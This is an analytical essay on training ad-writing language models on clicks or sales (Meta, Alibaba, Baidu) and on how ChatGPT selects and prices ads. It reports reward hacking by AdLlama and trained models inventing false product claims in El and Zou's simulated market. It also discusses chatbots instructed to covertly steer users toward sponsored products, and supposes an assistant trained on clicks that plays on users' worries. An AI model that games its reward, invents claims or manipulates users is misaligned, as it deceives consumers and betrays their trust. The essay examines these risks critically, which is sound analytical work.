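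In November 2023, Meta released Text Generation, a tool that suggests variations on text an advertiser has written. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and enter up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favors those that perform best. The first model learned to imitate rewrites that a larger model had produced under instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question"; it did not learn from clicks. A second version also imitated rewrites by human contractors. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a successor, AdLlama, to write text that people click.

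### Seven million pairs of ads

Click-through rates (CTRs) differ widely between restaurants and real estate, whatever the wording, so a list of ads with their CTRs would teach a model little about good writing. Meta had better data from an older tool that lets advertisers test several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 impressions and formed about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in the main text. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher CTR as preferred.

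They then trained a *reward model*, which gives each text a score *r*. The scores translate into a prediction about any pair:

probability that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the actual winners get high probabilities. Companies use the same method to train chatbots on the judgments of paid raters, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues treat each click or lack of a click as a small rating by a Facebook user. They also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

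On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, which is not much better than guessing, though some of the errors are unavoidable. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3% and get 2,000 impressions each, the better one will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model would often pick the text that got fewer clicks. The reward model also takes only text as input. If a true claim and a false one attract the same clicks, its training does not push it to score them differently.

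### A score minus two penalties

In the next step, the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring text more likely. The language model learned to maximize the average of:

score − β × drift − α × length

*Drift* measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. For a single ad, it is the logarithm of how many times more probable the ad has become. Penalizing drift keeps the model close to the fluent text it could already write. It also keeps the model's ads closer to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more reliable.

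*Length* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta added this penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The reward model presumably gave longer ads slightly higher scores, and without a penalty, even a slight advantage is enough to train the model to add sentences.

The following numbers are invented, with β at 0.1 and α at 0.003.

| | Short ad | Long ad |
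|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Times more probable than before training | 2 | 5 |
| Penalty for drift | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Tokens | 30 | 120 |
| Penalty for length | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Without the length penalty, the long ad would win by 1.14 to 0.93.

Despite the penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain point in training, even as their scores kept rising. The researchers think the language model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*. They therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small comparison by human raters to choose a version from partway through training. These checks work well against visibly bad text, but a fluent ad with an attractive false claim could pass all of them.

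### The trial on Facebook

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the newer of the two imitation models, then compared the CTRs of all the ads they created for Facebook's mobile feed with the aim of getting people to act. (Ads meant only to make a brand better known did not count.)

The CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. Dividing total clicks by total impressions gives a larger rise, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

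Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8), but no more ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret. Because the delivery system favors the best-performing variations, having more to choose from might explain some of the rise in CTR, even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average.

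The researchers call click-through rate a proxy for the true goal, the conversion rate, and say they used it because conversions are too rare to give a clear signal. They nevertheless describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But if the share of visitors who buy fell by 6.3%, advertisers would get 6.7% more clicks and no additional sales.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports conversions, the accuracy of the ads, or what users thought of them. Accuracy was a known problem, since the supplement mentions that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models contained more invented details than the human-written ones. Advertisers have to approve each text before anyone sees it. This is a safeguard because they know the product and are responsible for the claims, although they also want clicks.

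AdLlama was trained in a single round on past records, and people wrote all of the ads in its click data. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, who all work or worked at Meta, propose repeatedly feeding the results of machine-written ads back into training, so that the model could follow trends and try formats that nobody had used. They also suggest balancing clicks against other goals, such as creativity and the variety of ads that users see.

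### Learning from machine-written titles

The Chinese company Alibaba had already trained a model to write product titles for its shopping platform, using the results of machine-written ads, because ordinary prompting was not good enough. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that when they only prompted a language model for titles, people clicked 9.8% less than on titles written by merchants or the platform's staff.

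They therefore built a collection of successful titles, each with notes on its style. A model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating a different example each time. The platform tested these million titles against the human-written ones for two weeks on 5% of its traffic. Whenever a machine-written title got a higher CTR than the human-written title for the same product, the two became a training pair, which produced 500,000 pairs.

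Most products get few views in two weeks, so many of these wins were luck. In an earlier trial, models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with over 500. Chen, Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a separate group of users. They gave a pair full weight if the machine-written title won in both groups and half weight if it did not, and they gave more weight to larger gains in CTR. They then trained the model directly on the weighted pairs, without a separate reward model, to make each winning title more probable relative to the losing one.

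In the next two-week test, the trained model's titles beat the human ones for 60.2% of products and got 4.76% more clicks per view overall. Once the platform used the method on all its traffic, from late 2024, clicks per view rose by 1.11%, less than a quarter of the gain in the test, and revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. These gains are still worth a lot of money at this scale.

In every pair, a machine wrote the preferred title and a human wrote the rejected one. The model may therefore have learned to sound more like a machine as well as to attract clicks, since both would help it distinguish preferred titles from rejected ones. Chen, Ren and colleagues describe the human titles as informative but stuffed with keywords, and the new ones as concise and engaging. The keywords may have been useful to a shopper checking whether a cable fits their phone.

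### Rewards for sales, quality and variety

If clicks are a poor proxy, the obvious remedy is to reward the model for sales. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, do this for search ads at the Chinese company Baidu. Their model writes five ads for each query and learns from how each compares with the average of the five. The reward includes the predicted share of impressions that will lead to a click and then a conversion, along with two other components:

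- *Quality* covers the ad's length and format, its relevance to the query, its factual correctness, and the avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated or misleading claims.
- *Diversity* penalizes phrases of two to ten words that appear too often in the model's output. People tire of seeing the same text, and a model that has found one winning phrase will tend to repeat it everywhere.

The researchers added these rewards one at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps. "Semantic quality" here combines relevance, correctness and risk avoidance.

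| Rewards | Predicted conversions per impression | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but cut semantic quality by a quarter and diversity by more than half. Rewarding sales instead of clicks was therefore not enough to keep the ads accurate and relevant. The combined quality score does not show how much of the decline came from false claims and how much from irrelevant ones.

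When the researchers restored quality and diversity, predicted conversions fell by more than half. Some of the lost conversions were probably never real, because a model predicted them, and the language model may have been exploiting that model's mistakes, just as AdLlama exploited its reward model. Unlike the system in the fourth row, the full system applies the penalties for banned words and overused phrases to those words alone instead of the whole text, so the model can learn what to change. That improved all three measures slightly. However, the last two rows look better than they should, because the researchers evaluated the ads with the same measures that they had used as rewards.

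The live results are more encouraging. The full system raised conversions per impression by 9.19% over Baidu's older text generator, while a model trained only to imitate good ads raised them by 5.25%. Baidu's automatic screening for advertising rules approved 94% of the full system's ads, 83% of the imitation model's and 73% of the older generator's. A company can evidently increase sales and reduce violations at the same time if it includes both in the reward. However, Baidu wrote the rules and ran the screening itself.

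### Deception in a simulated market

The most direct test of whether such training makes a model less honest comes from El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The title refers to an essay about competitions in which everyone gives up something valuable in order to win. (They ran similar experiments with election campaigns and social media posts.)

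El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products from their Amazon descriptions, with instructions to stay true to the description. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini read two pitches for a product and chose one. Each customer had a short biography, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the reasons the customers gave.

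To measure deception, El and Zou had another model, GPT-4o, compare each of 1,024 pitches for new products with the product's description and flag any that might break US law on unfair or deceptive sales practices. In one example, the original model did not mention the material of a watch case, while a trained model called it "soft and flexible silicone", although the description did not mention silicone.

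| Model and training | Share of customers' choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The headline figures for sales and deception come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 percentage points in sales with the first method, which increased deception by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deception came from the second method and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked all the pitches three times. In two of the three rounds it flagged the same number from the trained and untrained models, so the whole increase comes from a single round.

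Qwen's results also fit poorly with the idea that models sold more by becoming less honest. Its deceptive pitches increased by 40% to 57%, but its sales hardly rose. The training itself may have made the model less careful, whether or not deception helped it sell. El and Zou could have checked this by training another model on randomly chosen pitches, but they report no such comparison.

Better evidence comes from a second set of customers, whom El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With these customers, the second method raised the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in all three rounds. In sales pitches, deception rose at least slightly in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The results for social media posts were less consistent. With the first audience, Qwen's posts contained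 invented figures almost three times as often after training with the second method, while Llama's contained fewer.

El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions by Llama before and after the second kind of training. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that false claims were the reason. Participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received a product, so they could not discover that a claim was false, return the product or leave a bad review. El and Zou say that real users might punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

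Two later studies of related tasks point weakly in the same direction. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training toward business goals raised a measure of deception from 21% to between 23% and 25%, and training toward honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%. A short run of reinforcement learning made no clear difference. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained to bargain for their own gain became better at it and less honest. The dishonesty was in their offers, while their language stayed bland, so a check for suspicious wording, like those at Baidu, might miss it.

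These effects are modest and come from brief training of small models. They make it plausible that rewarding a model for persuading customers produces some additional false claims, but 14% is not a reliable estimate for Facebook, because AdLlama had a different reward and a human approved each text. Meta could check for false claims directly by having people compare a sample of its ads with the products.

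### When the writer and the selector learn from the same clicks

When a company trains both its writing model and its ad-selection system on clicks, each affects the other's training data. None of the studies above tests this interaction, so most of what follows is inference from how the two systems work.

The selection system influences the writing model because it determines who sees each text. Suppose a gym tries two texts, one about losing weight and one about meeting people. The selection system predicts that the first will appeal to people who often click on diet ads, and shows it mostly to them. That text gets a CTR of 4% and the other gets 3%, although the same audience might have clicked equally on both. The reward model attributes the difference to the wording, and the writing model produces more text about losing weight. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues acknowledge that an ad's CTR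 depends on the delivery system as well as the users. The ads in each of their pairs have the same target audience, but Ali and colleagues found in their audit that Facebook can deliver two such ads to very different people.

The writing model also influences the selection system by changing which ads it can choose from. If many gyms adopt the suggested text about weight loss, the next click model gets more data about people who respond to weight-loss ads and less about everyone else.

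A simple calculation shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose 10% of ads exaggerate, and exaggerated ads have a CTR of 6% while honest ones have 5%. In each round, the writing model writes new ads that imitate the old ones in proportion to their clicks. (This rule is simpler than Meta's or Alibaba's.) If all ads get equal numbers of impressions, the ratio of exaggerated to honest ads grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after ten rounds 41% of ads exaggerate. If the selection system also gives each ad impressions in proportion to its CTR, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 per round, and after ten rounds 81% of ads exaggerate. With a selection system alone, exaggerated ads would get more impressions, but advertisers would still have to write them.

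Some companies connect the two systems more directly. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model for advertising tasks that can be rewarded according to how much existing click models predict its output will increase CTR. Engineers keep the click models fixed during this training, so training needs no new clicks from users. However, if the click models overrate certain phrases, the writing model will learn to use them, and the selection system will then favor the resulting ads because of the same error, which only later clicks could correct.

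Comparing ads in pairs also leaves out any effect that both ads share. If a misleading text makes people distrust ads, they will also click less on the honest text it is compared with, so the misleading text loses nothing in the comparison. This omission also has a benefit, because a text that gets people into the habit of clicking raises the CTR of both ads and so earns little extra reward. Training on pairs should therefore give a model less incentive to change people than the far-sighted learners had, but it also gives the model no incentive to preserve their trust.

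A publisher can weaken the loop by choosing more of what it shows at random. Alibaba's platform showed the competing titles for a product with equal probability, which largely prevented the selection system from favoring one title, although the system still decided which users saw the product. To measure the loop's effect, a publisher could train one writing model on clicks from randomly shown texts and another on clicks from normal delivery, then compare how varied and how accurate their ads are after several rounds.

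## Advertisements inside chatbots (2026)

A language model processes the conversation before ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows an ad. OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with some adult users in the United States. By late October it offered ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run them. Only people on the free plan and Go, a cheap paid plan, get ads. Each ad is a labeled card below the answer, with a headline, a short description, a picture and a link.

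### How a conversation becomes a query

On a search page, the user writes the query and advertisers bid on it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's software writes the query. Two of the company's engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the process in a post on 21 October. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* gives these steps:

1. A language model called the *orchestrator* reads the conversation and turns the relevant parts into one or more search queries.
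2. The system converts each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds ads with similar embeddings, even if they share no words with the query.
3. It removes ads that cannot run, for example because of the user's location or an exhausted budget.
4. It estimates how well each remaining ad fits the conversation and how likely a view, a click or a conversion is.
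5. The orchestrator sends the best candidates to a separate auction program, which picks the winner and sets the price.
6. A final check decides whether the winning ad is appropriate in this particular conversation.

The chatbot does not delay its answer for an ad. If the ad arrives too late, the user doesn't get one. The engineers call returning no ad "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

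In the engineers' example, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may then search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two. If the user has personalized ads turned on, the resulting ad can appear in an unrelated chat. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, describes a case where the shoes go on sale a few days later and the user gets an ad for the discount while revising a work email.

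Personalized ads in ChatGPT also depend on which ads the person has interacted with before, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026). Earlier choices also affect later ads on Facebook and Bing. For people who decline personalization, ChatGPT selects ads using the current topic, their general location and their device type.

Advertisers have less control over how their ads are matched to users than on a search page. They can write *context hints*, which describe conversations where an ad might be relevant, but OpenAI does not treat these as exact keywords or promise to follow them. Advertisers see only totals, such as views, clicks and conversions. OpenAI does not plan to show them users' prompts or the intent its software inferred. This protects users' privacy, but neither the user nor the advertiser can see the query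 used to match them.

The matching is sometimes crude. For *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, Buchodi recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to consenting users' phones. One user who was planning a trip to Beijing got an ad for Chinese food delivery. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that about one ad in seven was unrelated to the topic of the prompt. This count may include ads, like the shoe discount, that OpenAI's system chose based on earlier chats.

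### A second-price auction for one space

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". If relevance meant only the predicted click-through rate, this would be the rank-score auction that search engines have used for two decades, but Awan says that OpenAI also considers the quality of the landing page, the brand's popularity and whether the product offers something unusual. OpenAI has not published the weights.

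Awan also says that OpenAI chose this kind of pricing so that advertisers would bid honestly. Edelman and colleagues proved that an advertiser on a search page can gain by underbidding and taking a lower place. ChatGPT shows only one ad unit at a time, so there is no lower place to take, and Awan's argument is stronger than it was for search. Budgets complicate the argument, since an advertiser who expects to run out of money may prefer to save it for cheaper clicks.

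According to AdExchanger, OpenAI trains the orchestrator to check whether an ad has value for the user before it considers the advertiser. The public accounts do not explain how OpenAI measures that value. If the check is a minimum standard, how much advertisers pay still strongly affects which of the ads that meet it are chosen. And if OpenAI estimates user value mainly from clicks, the check adds little, because the auction already takes clicks into account.

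### From $60 per thousand views to a target cost

OpenAI's ad pricing went through the same stages as earlier online ad pricing, but in about nine months. OpenAI first charged by the view, at about $60 per thousand views and later as little as $25. The first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. In April OpenAI also began letting advertisers pay by the click, and it recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5.

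In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI justified the change partly by saying that a click can be a sign that the ad was relevant and helped the person make progress. Google made the same argument for search ads, and the same objections apply, since people also click by mistake or out of curiosity.

In panel data, the click-through rate of ChatGPT ads was 0.73% in the US and 1.91% in Brazil. At the US rate, a price of $60 per thousand views equals $8.22 per click. A price of $25 equals $3.42 per click, which is within the range of bids that OpenAI recommends. The panel's owner sells ad tracking, so it benefits if advertisers believe these ads are worth measuring. Brazil's higher rate may be partly due to novelty, since ads arrived there months later than in the US. The first web banners also had very high click rates.

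OpenAI then let advertisers ask the system to optimize for conversions, such as sales, and by November they could set a target cost and leave the bids to OpenAI. Suppose an advertiser will pay $40 for a sale. If the system predicts that 2% of the clicks in one kind of conversation will lead to a sale, it can bid 80 cents per click there. If it predicts 5% in another, it can bid $2. An advertiser billed by the click pays whether or not the sales follow, so it bears the loss if the predictions are too optimistic.

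Such predictions need data from the advertiser's website. Buchodi found that links in ChatGPT's ads carry an encrypted token. Tracking code on the advertiser's site stores the token for 30 days and sends it back to OpenAI with later events, such as looking at a product. An OpenAI job listing for an engineer to work on this data mentions "feedback loops for ranking, bidding, targeting". The reward has therefore moved from views to clicks and partly to sales, and each step has given the system more data about what people do after they leave the chat.

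### What advertisers got for their money

In a working paper dated October 2026, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze compared ChatGPT ads with Google search ads, using sales records from 102 advertisers' websites. Search Engine Journal reports that the average US visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 of revenue, compared with $2.45 from a paid search ad. The conversion rates were 0.37% for ChatGPT and 1.17% for search. These figures imply average orders of about $240 from ChatGPT and $210 from search, so ChatGPT visits brought in less revenue because fewer of them led to a purchase.

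Most advertisers did worse than the averages. Of the 87 that bought both ChatGPT and search ads in the US, 84 earned less per visit from ChatGPT. A group of 73 made no sales from a combined 18,726 ChatGPT visits. At the average conversion rate, they would have made about 69. One advertiser accounted for 66% of all purchases across the 102 sites, and the gap between ChatGPT and search is even wider without it.

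Kaiser and Schulze also calculated the price at which a ChatGPT click would bring in as much revenue per dollar as a search click. In the 16 accounts with suitable data, the median search click cost $0.72, so:

equal-return price = $0.72 × ($0.89 ÷ $2.45) ≈ $0.26

The estimate ranges from $0.05 to $0.57, depending on which advertisers are in the sample. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click, far more than the top of that range.

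There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The advertisers chose to buy the ads. Their sites credit a sale only to the last click before the visit, so a purchase by someone who saw an ad in ChatGPT and later went directly to the shop would not be credited to the ad. OpenAI warns that tracking tools may record its software's automated reviews of advertisers' pages as paid traffic. Any such visits in the data would lower the revenue per visit. Kaiser used to work for the company that supplied the data and now advises it, although the paper says the company had no role in the research.

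OpenAI has published a better result from one online shop, whose sales over 28 days were three times what it spent on ads. But this is much weaker evidence than the 102 sites, because it is a single case and OpenAI, which sells the ads, chose it.

### Did the ads drive people away?

ChatGPT also sends people to websites for free, through links in its answers. To test whether ads had made ChatGPT less useful, Kaiser and Schulze counted these unpaid visits to 1,898 sites in the first 13 weeks after ads arrived. They compared the trend with visits to the same sites from ordinary search results. They also compared the result with the European Union, where ads did not start until 24 August, after their data ended.

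By this measure, unpaid visits fell by 5.9%, with a range from a fall of 12.6% to a rise of 1.2%. ChatGPT had been spreading faster in North America than in Europe, and when Kaiser and Schulze adjusted for this, the estimated fall grew to between 7.2% and 8.4%, with ranges that excluded zero. They summarize this as a moderate decrease of about 6% to 8%.

The estimate depends on the assumption that without ads, visits in both places would have followed the same trend. If visits in the countries with ads had already been falling behind by 1% a week, the average gap over 13 weeks would be 7%, even if the ads had no effect.

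Researchers usually check for this by comparing trends before the launch. Kaiser and Schulze found no clear difference when they combined all the countries, but four of the five rollout groups failed the test when checked separately. They also ran the combined test on 100 simulated rollouts with no ads, and it flagged 49 of them. At the usual threshold, a reliable test would flag about five.

The four failures are still a concern even though the test produces so many false alarms. The false alarms suggest either that visits in different countries often drift apart for reasons unrelated to ads, or that the test underestimates how much visits vary by chance. In both cases, a gap of 6% to 8% may not be unusual, and the ranges around it are probably too narrow.

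Even if the fall was real, it could have happened because people used ChatGPT less, learned to distrust it, or clicked on the ad instead of a link in the answer. The data include no prompts or ad impressions, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. The conversion rate hardly changed among the unpaid visits that remained.

In March, OpenAI (2026) said that it saw no impact on measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. But OpenAI sells the ads, and trust may take longer than six weeks to change. At Google, measuring how users had adjusted to worse ads took months. OpenAI could get much better evidence than Kaiser and Schulze's by keeping ads away from a random group of free users for a year or two, as Facebook does, and publishing how they compare with users who see ads.

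### Checking that ads stay out of the answers

OpenAI promises users that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Its engineers say that separate models and code produce the ads and the answers. They say both can use the conversation, but the choice of ad does not feed back into the answer. The design is sensible, but Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI's description is not independent evidence that the separation holds.

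Outsiders can only partly check whether ads are separate from answers. Buchodi's recordings show that ads arrive in the same data stream as the answer, but as distinct objects with their own format. This confirms that the ad card is separate from the answer's text, but the recordings cannot show how OpenAI trained the model that wrote the text.

SE Ranking found that in 96% of cases, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This result would be unlikely if buying an ad normally led to a citation. But an answer cites only a few of the many possible sources, so most advertisers would be missing from it anyway. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, and check whether the answers become more favorable to its products.

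ChatGPT is not a reliable source on its own ads. According to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, it told a reporter that ads appeared only on mobile devices, which OpenAI confirmed was untrue.

### An assistant that earns from clicks

The separation matters because a chatbot influences what its user wants next much more than a search page does. A search engine answers a query with a list, while a chatbot can ask a question, suggest a next step or mention a problem the user had not thought of, and each of these can lead to a topic where advertisers pay well.

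In the design OpenAI describes, the ad-selection system uses the conversation to choose ads but does not write the assistant's answers. If OpenAI rewards this system for clicks, it may have the same problems as earlier ad systems: it may favor misleading ads, collect data mostly on people it already reaches, or target the minority of users who respond to clickbait. These problems would not change the assistant's answers.

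An assistant whose own training rewarded ad clicks would resemble the far-sighted learner in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which first found out a user's leanings, then changed them, and then collected the clicks. In conversation, the assistant could learn what worries a person, dwell on it, and let the ad system offer the remedy. A former OpenAI researcher who resigned after the company announced ads warned in the *New York Times* that people tell chatbots about matters such as medical fears, and that this creates a potential for manipulation that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

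No public evidence shows that OpenAI trains ChatGPT's answers on ad clicks, and the company's description of its system implies that it doesn't. Awan also told AdExchanger that OpenAI isn't using ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. However, the ad system already writes a short introduction that connects the ad to the conversation. OpenAI may also change advertisers' headlines, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). If OpenAI used clicks to train the system that writes this text, the result would be similar to Meta's AdLlama, but with access to the user's conversation.

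Clicks could also shape the answers less directly. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of the assistant that are equally helpful, but the second more often ends by offering to compare products, which raises the share of conversations with a commercial question from 10% to 12%. Suppose also that ads appear on 26% of commercial questions, as SE Ranking found, that people click 0.73% of those ads, and that each click earns OpenAI $3. A million conversations then bring in about $570 with the first version and $680 with the second. If the company counts ad revenue when choosing which version to launch, it will tend to pick the second.

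If OpenAI chose between versions of its assistant based on ad revenue, the assistant could become more commercial without any ad influencing a particular answer. OpenAI would still be keeping its promise that ads don't influence answers. There is no sign that OpenAI chooses versions this way, but its promise would be stronger if it said that ad revenue plays no part in the choice.

### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

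Researchers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which a company adds ads to a chatbot's replies or instructs it to promote them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works personalized product ads into its replies. Participants saw labeled ads, unlabeled ads or no ads. They had trouble noticing the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they knew about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. User ratings would therefore be a poor safeguard against hidden advertising, because people can only object to ads they notice.

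*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of position. Participants choose a book. Some use an ordinary search page that ranks sponsored books higher, and others use a chatbot that puts sponsored books first but describes them neutrally. A third group uses a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. In a further condition, the chatbot is also instructed to hide the persuasion.

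The researchers record whether each person picks a sponsored book, whether they would rather keep it than take $1, and whether they noticed any bias. They then reveal which books were sponsored and let people choose again. A system that counts clicks records only whether the person picked the sponsored book. The $1 offer and the second choice help show whether the person got something they wanted. A chatbot company could run the same checks on its own ads.

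Users may have a simple defense against sponsored recommendations, at least for now. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats an earlier study of whether chatbots follow a company's instruction to steer people toward sponsored products. It covers ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment, and its central estimate was close to the original. A request of about thirty tokens for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. This helps only users who suspect the chatbot is steering them, and a company could train its model to fill in the table less helpfully.

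None of these experiments rewards a model for clicks. The closest evidence is still El and Zou's simulated market, where training small models on customers' choices seems to have produced slightly more false claims. A model instructed to promote a product is also easier to catch than one trained to do so, because the instruction exists in writing and training leaves no such record in the conversation.

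### The pressure to mix ads and answers

Visits from ChatGPT's ordinary links seem much more likely to lead to a conversion than visits from its ads. Before the ads arrived, unpaid visits from ChatGPT had a conversion rate of 2.21% in Kaiser and Schulze's data, about six times the rate for ad visits in the US. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different websites and countries. One plausible explanation is that people trust a recommendation in the answer more than an ad below it.

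Kaiser and Schulze suggest that moving ads into the answers could make each click more valuable but also make more people distrust what ChatGPT tells them. OpenAI would gain the extra revenue immediately and might lose users only later, so a short experiment could make the change look more profitable than it is.

OpenAI says it puts user trust first, user value second and advertiser value third, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. But the engineering post mentions exploring "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* describes job listings that refer to native and conversational ads. These plans do not contradict the promise about answers, because a native ad can still have a clear label, but they would make it harder for users to tell where the answer stops. Digiday's *OpenAI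 would like to remind marketers* notes that Facebook and Google made pledges about trust too, and predicts that the real test will come when OpenAI struggles to reach its revenue target of $2.5 billion.

In May 2025 Google extended ads in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries on its search pages, to desktop computers. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, SE Ranking found ads on 29% of commercial prompts, slightly more than in ChatGPT. On healthcare prompts, it found ads on only 2.6% in AI Mode, compared with 28.7% in ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy keeps ads out of sensitive personal conversations, but its engineers distinguish between people who discuss their own mental health and people who want to learn about mental illness. Many of the healthcare prompts may have been of the second kind. Google also gives advertisers an approximate search term for each conversational search, so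 they can at least see how its software interpreted the user's request.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. Its Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots. In one, a man asks a trainer how to get a six-pack and gets a sales pitch for insoles that make him taller. Without ads, Claude has no ad clicks to learn from. Anthropic still earns more if people keep paying for Claude, so it has a reason to make the assistant hard to give up. But subscribers can stop paying if they feel badly advised, while an advertiser may be satisfied as long as users click.
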